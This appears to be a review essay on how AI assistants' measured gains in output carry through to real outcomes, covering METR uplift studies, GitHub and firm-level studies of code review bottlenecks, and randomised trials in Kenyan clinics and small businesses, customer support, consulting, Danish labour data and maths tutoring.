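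*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, November 2026) reports a pilot of the fixed-task design that also avoids asking anyone to work without AI. All participants spent eight hours trying to speed up the same program for training a language model. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, the older Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

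This design solves the problem of refusal by measuring how much more the newer model helps than the older one. It cannot show how much either model helps compared with working alone, but a comparison between models is more useful to a buyer choosing between two assistants. The design's weakness is that it uses a single task, which METR could score easily because a program's running time is a number. Much research can't be scored this way, and the newer model's advantage may be larger or smaller there.

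GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that the main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, rather than money. It also notes that long, rigorous studies do not fit AI companies' release schedules, and proposes a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months, to check whether benchmark results hold up.

METR has also measured results for a whole company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team reviewed computing power, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving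 on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Model improvement is much closer than programming speed to what Anthropic wants from its researchers. Nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could keep a task out of the study. But METR could not compare Anthropic with a similar company working without AI, so it had to rule out other causes one by one. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR says much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check which interpretation fits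 best.

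## Following a gain in coding through to released software

Software developers save their work in systems that record the date and author of every change. Researchers can therefore follow a gain from AI from the first lines of code to a product that people install. Most earlier studies measured only the early steps. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity published between 2022 and 2025. Nine measured how long a task took, four counted commits (sets of changes that a developer saves together) and one counted lines of code.

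Across these studies, AI raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.58). The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments but only 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two could easily be due to chance. Laboratory tasks are short and require little knowledge of existing code. They also tend to end when the code works, whereas at a company someone still has to review it, merge it with other people's changes and release it.

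### From commits to releases

On a typical project, a developer bundles several commits into a pull request, which colleagues review before adding it to the project. When enough has changed, the team packages the project as a numbered release for people to use. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one step that also appears at a later one. If commits double and releases rise by 20%, a fifth of the gain in commits has passed through to releases.

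Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gain at each step for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant code-hosting site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people whose AI use went undetected.

The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and submit a pull request. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

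| Step | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | About 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | About 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | About 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | About 30% |

About a sixth of the total gain in commits reached releases. But the last column adds effects from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to effects from a different group who adopted agents in 2025. It also includes no separate effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those agents can't publish releases themselves. Interactive agents alone give a cleaner comparison. With them, commits rose 109% and releases rose 20%, so the percentage gain in releases was just under a fifth of the gain in commits.

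Even that comparison involves different groups of developers. Demirer and colleagues calculated percentage changes from each person's earlier activity, so the release figures leave out anyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, roughly seven in eight agent users. Those who remained were probably more active than average, and more active developers gained less from AI. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. If the people who made releases resembled the most active quarter, about a third of their gain in commits carried through to releases. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect shrank from each step to the next at all levels of activity, so the mix of people cannot explain the whole decline.

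People may also try a new tool just as they start a busy period. To check for this, the researchers studied developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run on any machine. These developers' commits rose by 23% in the long run. Some of the apparent gain from AI may therefore come from busy periods, though probably not most of it.

The drop in the gain from lines of code to commits is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than the later drops are. AI agents tend to write longer code than people do, which inflates line counts more easily than it inflates the later measures.

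This study covers only public projects, while much commercial software is private. Chen and Stratton studied private work at 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. In the August 2026 version of their paper, coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues, which are items on a firm's task list that it closes once the code is in use. These rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the same was true of larger projects and features.

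The estimate for agents rules out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12%. It is consistent with no effect, but also with resolved issues rising by about half as much as pull requests. Firms might also have started putting more work into each issue, in which case a simple count would understate output. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer and found no sign that issues had grown.

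### How a bottleneck absorbs the gain

Suppose a new feature takes 100 hours of work: 30 hours of coding, 20 of review and 50 of everything else, such as deciding what to build, talking to customers and testing. AI cuts coding to 10 hours, but review rises to 30 because the code is longer and nobody on the team wrote it line by line. The feature now takes 10 + 30 + 50 = 90 hours. A team with 900 hours a month goes from finishing nine features to finishing ten, an 11% increase, although coding is three times as fast.

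| Case | Coding | Review | Other | Total hours | Rise in features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | – |
| Faster coding, slower review | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 | 11% |
| Faster coding, same review | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 25% |
| Instant coding, same review | 0 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 43% |
| Faster coding, mostly automated review | 10 | 5 | 50 | 65 | 54% |
| Faster coding, slower review, other work halved | 10 | 30 | 25 | 65 | 54% |

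Even if coding took no time at all, the gain would be smaller than from halving the time spent on other work, which takes up most of the total. A manager who knows how many hours go to coding and to other work can estimate the largest possible benefit of faster coding before buying anything.

The calculation assumes that people can switch between coding and review, but sometimes they can't. Suppose only two senior engineers may approve changes, and together they have 200 hours a month for review. If the review time per feature rises from 20 hours to 30, they can approve fewer than seven features a month instead of ten. The company would then finish a third fewer features, while unreviewed code piled up.

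Chen and Stratton found signs of this bottleneck at firms that adopted agents. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The researchers conclude that review limits how much of the gain reaches finished software.

Demirer and colleagues expressed the same idea as a formula. If the output of one step is multiplied by *G*, the output of the next is multiplied by

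(*θG*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*θ* measures how strongly a step depends on the material it receives, and *σ* measures how easily more material can make up for a shortage of human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which make *ρ* equal to −3. With *σ* this low, extra code is of little use without extra review.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once gives 1.54 for files, compared with a measured 1.51. Applying it four more times gives 1.09 for releases, compared with a measured 1.10. If a tool could produce unlimited code but did nothing else, the formula would give only about 9% more releases.

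The researchers fitted the formula to those same figures, so the close match is not independent evidence for it. The formula also assumes that people spend no more effort on later steps than before, though a developer who finishes coding early can help with review. Interactive agents are a better test. The formula predicts about 9% more releases for them too, but the measured rise was 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to agents also helping with later steps, for example by summarising changes for reviewers.

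### A company that automated much of its review

A company can relieve the bottleneck by having people review less of the code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave staff twelve months to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools.

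Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI may not account for all of that rise. He and colleagues compared developers' changes in output with those of their coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average adoption effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those figures are too low, because these methods attribute much of the company-wide rise in early 2026 to causes other than AI.

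Developers may game a public target, here by splitting one change into several pull requests. He et al. found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests for new features more than doubled. Those for bug fixes rose even more, to 2.6 times the earlier number, but the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old bugs or ones that AI had introduced. Fixes for AI's bugs would count towards the target even though they only undo damage.

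The number of pull requests tripled across the company, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company gave much of the work to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

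The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it is a crude check, because a revert happens only when someone notices a problem and decides to remove the whole change. It would not catch code that works today but is hard to modify next year, or a security flaw that nobody has found. He and colleagues did not have records of failures in the running product.

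They also did not measure whether customers got more from the product. Pull requests are merged before release, so the doubling is consistent with the smaller gains in releases and resolved issues. The doubling shows that one well-funded company could get far more code through review by changing how it reviews.

Spending on AI grew much faster than output. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. That spending may still be small next to an engineer's salary, but a company that reports only the doubling leaves out this cost and the reduction in human review.

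### From releases to users

More releases do not necessarily mean that people use more software. Demirer and colleagues therefore counted new apps in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, the number recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 after a long decline. The number on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, changed little.

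Total use of new apps did not rise with the number released. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores with usage data. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

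Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the extra apps reach hardly anyone, which seems right. They also argue that the new apps did not help users find software that suits them better. The evidence for this is weaker, because the number of apps that find a small audience can rise while their share falls. The share of Apple apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, so it would take 50% more new apps to produce the same number with ten ratings. By April 2026, the store was receiving at least twice as many new apps as before.

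Total use is also a poor measure of benefit to users. Someone who replaces a general budgeting app with one designed for freelance musicians may be much better off, though total downloads barely change.

### Reasons to expect more

A low pass-through can still leave a large benefit. With 30% more releases, a company that used to publish ten versions of its product a year would publish thirteen with the same developers. Anyone who heard only that figure would probably call the tools a success, and it looks disappointing only when compared with the 180% rise in commits.

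A count of releases also understates the gain if developers with AI put more improvements into each release. Counting code can understate it too. In *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity*, Tomaz, Guenes and colleagues (2026) studied 21 developers at a consulting firm before and after they received AI tools. On one project, completed "story points", the team's own estimates of task size, rose by 59%, but the researchers found no significant change in the number of lines of code developers committed. This is weak evidence, because there was no comparison group and a team can complete more points by assigning more to the same task. But AI could help developers choose better solutions without making them write more code.

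Firms may also need time to reorganise. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on industrial AI at American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. They found that AI reduced productivity and profits at first, especially at older businesses, and raised performance later. Those manufacturers are only loosely comparable to firms using coding agents, but the company that He and colleagues studied also improved gradually. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, and doubled after about nine months of use. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but an uncertain 12% in older ones, where developers may have more to reorganise.

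Some code had not shipped yet. Quartz (2026) notes that code written today may reach users weeks or months later. The effect on releases had been growing gradually when Demirer and colleagues measured it five to seven months after adoption, and a product with one release a year could easily have had no release in that period.

The agents have also improved. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits first declined, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues' data on developers end in March 2026. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers expect better AI to ease the later bottlenecks.

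Chen and Stratton have since extended their data from March to August 2026. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) thinks the update supports his view that developers now produce code faster than they can read it. If he is right, another five months of experience with the tools did not remove the review bottleneck.

App downloads don't cover the software that companies write for their own staff, which may account for much of the benefit. A program that saves 30 accountants an hour a week never appears in an app store. This objection applies less to Chen and Stratton's result, because their issue records cover private work. If internal software explained the whole gap, resolved issues should have risen about as much as pull requests.

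### Data that would separate the explanations

A firm can look for its bottleneck by recording when each piece of work enters and leaves every step. If review limits output, finished code will wait for reviewers, who will be fully occupied. If the limit is deciding what to build, reviewers will sometimes run out of work. The firm can then test whether review is the main limit by giving some randomly chosen teams more time for it. If their releases don't increase, review was not the main limit. The charity could do the same with the dates on which advisers finish a letter, a colleague approves it and the tribunal receives it.

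Trials that randomise individual tasks can miss delays at a shared bottleneck such as code review. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed*, recommends randomising tasks and suggests giving those without AI the same improved working practices as those with it, so that a company doesn't credit AI with the benefits of better meetings. But if the same reviewers handle both kinds of task, code from the AI tasks lengthens the wait for everyone, and the comparison makes AI look better than it is for the company as a whole. An evaluator needs to randomise teams with their own reviewers to capture that delay.

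To separate the effect of reorganisation from that of better models, researchers need to compare firms that adopted AI at different times. In any given month, a firm that adopted 18 months ago and one that adopted six months ago can use the same models. If pass-through is consistently higher at firms with more experience, they have probably learned or reorganised. If it jumps at all firms soon after a new model appears, the model is the more likely cause. The comparison would be much more convincing if adoption dates were random. In their study of a single company, He and colleagues could not separate the two effects. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

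Delays between coding and release are easier to study. A researcher can record how much of the code developers wrote in one month has reached users after three, six and twelve months. If most of the missing gain appears within a year, the short studies ended too early.

None of these records show whether the software is worth having. Shore defines productivity as the value produced divided by the money spent, so a company would need to measure both. For an internal tool, the company could measure how many staff still use the tool after three months and how long their work takes. For a commercial product, it could give a new feature to a random half of customers and compare renewals and complaints between the two groups. It would also need to count failures in the running product and track the cost of AI and repairs.

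The best experiment for explaining the flat downloads would be for app stores to show a random selection of new apps more prominently and measure how many people keep using them. If people keep these apps as often as they kept new apps before coding agents arrived, good apps are probably going unnoticed. If people delete them sooner, the extra apps are probably worse.

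## Field experiments in customer service, business and medicine

The software studies measure outcomes only as far as releases and downloads, but researchers in other fields have measured how AI assistants affect patients' recoveries, business owners' profits and employees' pay. Most of these studies used models that are now several generations old, from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4o in 2025. Newer models might produce larger effects, though the outcomes also depend on what people do with the advice.

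### Better notes, similar recoveries

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma treat most everyday illnesses. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the notes an officer types during a visit and shows a green light for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. In an early study of 39,849 visits, independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

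In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients did better when their clinicians worked with AI support. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and analysed 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and doctors who did not know which group a patient belonged to decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

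Treatment failed for 102 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 in the other (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The two comparisons probably differ because clinics contributed patients to the two groups in different proportions. The Kawangware clinic, for example, supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. If such clinics see sicker people, the raw figures make AI look worse than it is. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and results at 14 of the 16 clinics also favored AI, but the interval is still consistent with no effect.

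The improvement in output was much clearer. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with AI were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, put this result in the title of its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), and reported in the text that short-term patient outcomes had not changed significantly.

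Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The experts judged each visit from its written record, and officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into that record. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in the particular decisions they examined, such as prescribing antibiotics for fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons covered few patients. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied, which is unsurprising because they never saw the tool.

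### Advice to business owners

In a trial published in March 2026, Rembrand Koning and two colleagues told some of 515 fast-growing startups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

The comparison firms were also free to use AI, so this result reflects the effect of knowing what to do with AI rather than having access to it. Startup revenue is also very uneven, and a few successes can change the average substantially, so the result does not imply that a given firm would double its sales by reading case studies.

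An earlier trial that Koning worked on let people decide how to use an AI assistant. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including poultry farms, fast-food shops and internet cafes. In 2023, half received a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the other half received business guides, which almost nobody used. Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenue and profit in four surveys, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

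On average, the assistant changed the score by 0.05 standard deviations (95% interval −0.06 to 0.16), but the results differed widely between weaker and stronger businesses, a comparison the researchers had planned before the trial. Among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, revenue and profit fell by about 8%, or 0.09 standard deviations (−0.15 to −0.03). Among the other owners, they rose by about 15%, or 0.19 standard deviations, though the interval included zero (−0.02 to 0.38). The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says only that the stronger owners "may have benefited".

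Both groups of owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each on average, but they used different suggestions. The weaker owners were more likely to cut prices or advertise. About 39% of those without the assistant mentioned doing so, and the assistant raised this share by 12 percentage points. Stronger owners described changes that suited their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts. This part of the study was exploratory and relied on the owners' descriptions, but it offers a plausible reason why the same assistant could help one business and hurt another.

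### Support agents and consultants

Weaker workers have tended to gain the most when the work consists of set tasks. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. In 2020 and 2021, the company gradually gave some of them an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested replies. The researchers compared changes in the work of agents who had the assistant with changes in the work of those who did not.

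The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more per hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more per hour than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. The software was trained on the chats of top agents, so it probably offered them little that was new.

A resolved problem is closer to an outcome than a well-written reply is, but nearly all of the gain was in speed. The company could fix the same number of problems in 13% fewer hours, but the share of chats that ended in a solution rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction stayed the same. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay, so they could not tell whether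 agents earned more for the extra work.

Occasional software outages let the researchers see what agents had learned from the assistant. During outages, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than before they had it. Agents who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no such improvement, which suggests that people picked up better habits by trying the suggestions. But outages were rare, the chats in those hours may have been unusual, and the records for them show only how long each chat lasted. Some of the shorter chats may have left the customer's problem unsolved.

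The experiment with management consultants measured an earlier step in the results chain. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). About half did 18 tasks that suited the model, such as proposing and marketing a new product. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of these tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders gave their work higher marks. According to Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026), consultants who started in the weaker half improved by about 43%, compared with 17% for the rest.

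The other half of the consultants worked on a business problem that required them to combine company figures with interviews. It was chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. The right answer was reached by 84% of consultants without AI, 71% with AI, and 60% with AI and training, though the difference between the last two groups could be chance. Graders nevertheless rated the answers of consultants with AI as more coherent, with average scores of 6.9 for AI alone and 7.3 for AI with training, compared with 5.9 without AI.

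GPT-4's weakness matters less now, since current models can solve many problems that it could not. But the consultants' answers never went to a client, so even the good results show only that they produced better documents faster. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that, in general, controlled experiments are better at isolating what AI does, while experiments in real workplaces are better at showing how people behave when they use it.

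Cruces and colleagues also found that AI narrowed differences among 1,174 adults in Argentina, who each answered an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. More educated people outscored less educated ones by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The Kenyan owners had a harder job than the people in these experiments, because they also had to decide which problem to work on and which suggestions to reject. That may explain why the weaker owners lost money while weaker workers elsewhere improved.

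### Pay in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations well suited to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. Workers who used chatbots earned 4% to 9% more than similar workers who did not, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT appeared. Over the next two years, chatbot use made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect on earnings among daily users or among people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day.

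Workers and employers chose whether to use AI, so this was not an experiment. Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, and the 2% limit depends on an adjustment for that trend. The 2025 version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, gave a limit of 1%, so both figures are best treated as approximate.

Only people's occupations changed. Chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish employees. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that AI may help people enter better-paid work. But people often change jobs to get a raise, and the study compares these users with everyone in work rather than with job changers who did not use AI.

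### How far each study followed the effect

The table starts with the studies that stopped earliest in the results chain.

| Study and AI used | Setting and sample | Comparison | Effect | Last step measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, GPT-4 | 758 consultants | Random: AI or no AI | 12.2% more suitable tasks completed; right answers on the unsuitable task fell from 84% to 60–71% | Graded output |
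| Early Penda study, AI Consult | 39,849 clinic visits in Kenya | Clinicians without the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Clinical errors |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, GPT-3 | 5,172 support agents | Agents without access | 15% more problems resolved per hour; satisfaction unchanged | Customer's problem resolved |
| Agweyu and colleagues, GPT-4o | 9,347 patients in Kenya | Random: clinical officers with or without the tool | Odds of treatment failure 0.77 times as high (0.55 to 1.08) | Patient's health after 14 days |
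| Otis and colleagues, GPT-4 | 640 small businesses in Kenya | Random: AI adviser or business guides | 0.05 standard deviations (−0.06 to 0.16) | Revenue and profit over two months |
| Startup trial, various AI tools | 515 startups | Firms not told about others' uses of AI | 1.9 times the revenue | Revenue |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, chatbots of 2022–2024 | 25,000 workers in Denmark | Non-users, before and after ChatGPT | No change; more than 2% ruled out | Earnings and hours after two years |

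Apart from the startup trial, the studies that measured output or speed found clear average gains, but those that measured health, profit or pay did not. The likely explanations are that gains in output and speed do not improve these outcomes, or that they do but the studies were too small or too short to detect the improvement.

### Is the benefit lost on the way?

In the Penda trial, much good advice did not change what clinicians did. Experts reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%, and the experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A more accurate model would not solve this problem, though it might catch mistakes that AI Consult did not flag.

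A better treatment plan may not improve a patient's health. Some patients don't take the medicine, and many would have recovered even after the wrong treatment. Suppose an assistant improves the plan in 10 of every 100 visits, half of those patients follow the plan, and one in five of those who follow it would not have recovered otherwise. Then 1 patient in 100 benefits (10 × ½ × ⅕). The losses at each step aren't unusually large, but together they reduce a ten-point improvement in plans to a one-point improvement in health.

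The weaker business owners in Kenya acted on the advice but did worse because they chose badly among the suggestions. An AI business adviser could address this by collecting details of costs and past sales before recommending a discount. Officers ignoring good alerts is a different problem, which Penda could address by asking them to give a reason when they reject a red alert.

The Danish results are harder to interpret. The 2025 version of the study reported that workers saved an average of 3% of their time. If workers had received all of that gain as pay, their earnings would have risen by 3%, which the data rule out. The data do allow a 1.5% rise, which would be half the gain. Employers may have kept the rest, but the researchers could not check this because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022. Workers may also have overestimated the time they saved, as the programmers in METR's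 first trial did. If so, the true saving was less than 3%.

### Were the studies too small or too short?

The confidence intervals show which of these studies make a useful effect unlikely and which simply could not tell.

| Result | 95% interval | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failures at Penda | Odds ratio 0.55 to 1.08 | A large rise in failures | A fall of a quarter, or no change |
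| Revenue and profit, all Kenyan owners | −0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations | A gain of 20% | A gain of 10%, or a small loss |
| Revenue and profit, weaker Kenyan owners | −0.15 to −0.03 standard deviations | Any gain in the first two months | A small or moderate loss |
| Earnings of Danish chatbot users | Within about 2% of zero | A rise of 3% | A rise of 1% |

The percentages for all Kenyan owners are approximate. They are based on the assumption that 0.1 standard deviations corresponds to 8% or 9% of revenue and profit, as the results for the two halves imply.

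The Penda trial is the clearest example of a study that failed to find an effect but did not rule out a useful one. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more, and conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is a modest benefit in absolute terms, but only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a failure to begin with. Running the model costs about $40 per 1,000 patients, or $8 for each failure prevented if the estimate is right. Most health services would pay that, even if training and software made the true cost several times higher.

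The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was an ambitious target for a tool that only comments on notes. To detect a smaller fall, from 2% to 1.5%, the formula for sample size gives 16 × 0.02 × 0.98/0.005², or about 12,500 patients per group. Randomising officers instead of patients raises this by half, on the researchers' assumptions, to about 19,000, four times as many patients as the trial had. Hospital admissions and deaths affected 14 patients with AI and 17 without. The researchers were advised that detecting a difference in these outcomes would require more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

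Experiments in online shops can have samples large enough to reveal changes in sales that are too small for a trial with 640 shops to detect. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reports randomised experiments with millions of users and products on a retail platform, where the company's records show who bought what. The later version, *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026), covers seven uses of AI at different stages of a customer's visit. But the researchers measured short-term sales, which benefit the seller but do not necessarily leave customers better off.

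A larger sample would not capture effects that appear after a study ends. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and, after an alert from AI Consult, referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. One case does not show that the tool often catches what clinicians would miss. But a child sent home with such a defect could seem well for two weeks, so a 14-day measure might well miss the benefit of finding it. Treatment for high blood pressure or diabetes also takes far longer than two weeks to prevent harm.

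A longer follow-up could also change the Kenyan result. Advertising costs money immediately and may bring in customers later, so some of the weaker owners' losses may have been temporary. But discounts that attract no new customers would keep losing money. A survey a year later could have shown whether the losses continued.

The two explanations for small effects often apply together, because a benefit that is much smaller by the time it reaches the outcome takes a much larger sample to detect. In the treatment-plan example, about 400 visits per group would be enough to detect the ten-point improvement in plans, but detecting the one-point improvement in health would take thousands.

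An evaluator can reduce this problem by studying only the cases that the assistant could affect. Suppose the charity's assistant flags missing medical evidence in a fifth of cases and raises the win rate in those cases by 15 percentage points, but makes no difference to the rest. The gain across all cases is 3 points, and the charity would need about 8,800 cases to detect it. Instead, it could run the assistant on every case, show the flags to advisers in a random half, and compare win rates among only the flagged cases. It would need about 350 flagged cases, which it would find in roughly 1,800 cases overall. That would take seven months, while 8,800 cases would take nearly three years.

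## Outcomes that appear later and early measures that predict them

The charity could count every appeal in its trial and still miss an effect on its own staff. Suppose a new adviser drafts letters with the assistant for a year. Her letters are good from the first week, but she also has to speak for clients at hearings and notice when a draft is wrong. Nobody can tell whether she has learned to do either until she works without the assistant. Several experiments have tested people this way.

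### Practising with AI, then sitting an exam without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. The researchers assigned each of about fifty classes to practise with books and notes, a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or a GPT-4 tutor. Teachers had given the tutor the solutions and a list of common mistakes, and it was instructed to offer hints without giving away the answer.

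The table shows average scores out of 100, calculated from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper.

| | Books and notes | Plain chatbot | Hint-giving tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems, with help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the exam. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no measurable difference to exam scores. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both tools taught pupils a great deal.

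The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it each practice problem, so pupils might have learned wrong methods from it. But pupils did not do clearly worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where its reasoning failed most often. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mainly used it as a crutch. Current models would get far more of these problems right, which might make copying more tempting. The tutor had access to the solutions and also withheld them from pupils, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these two features.

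Pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. The exam came at the end of the same session, so the trial does not show what pupils remembered by the end of the year.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults learning something they might need at work. They gave two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to 52 programmers who had never used it. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

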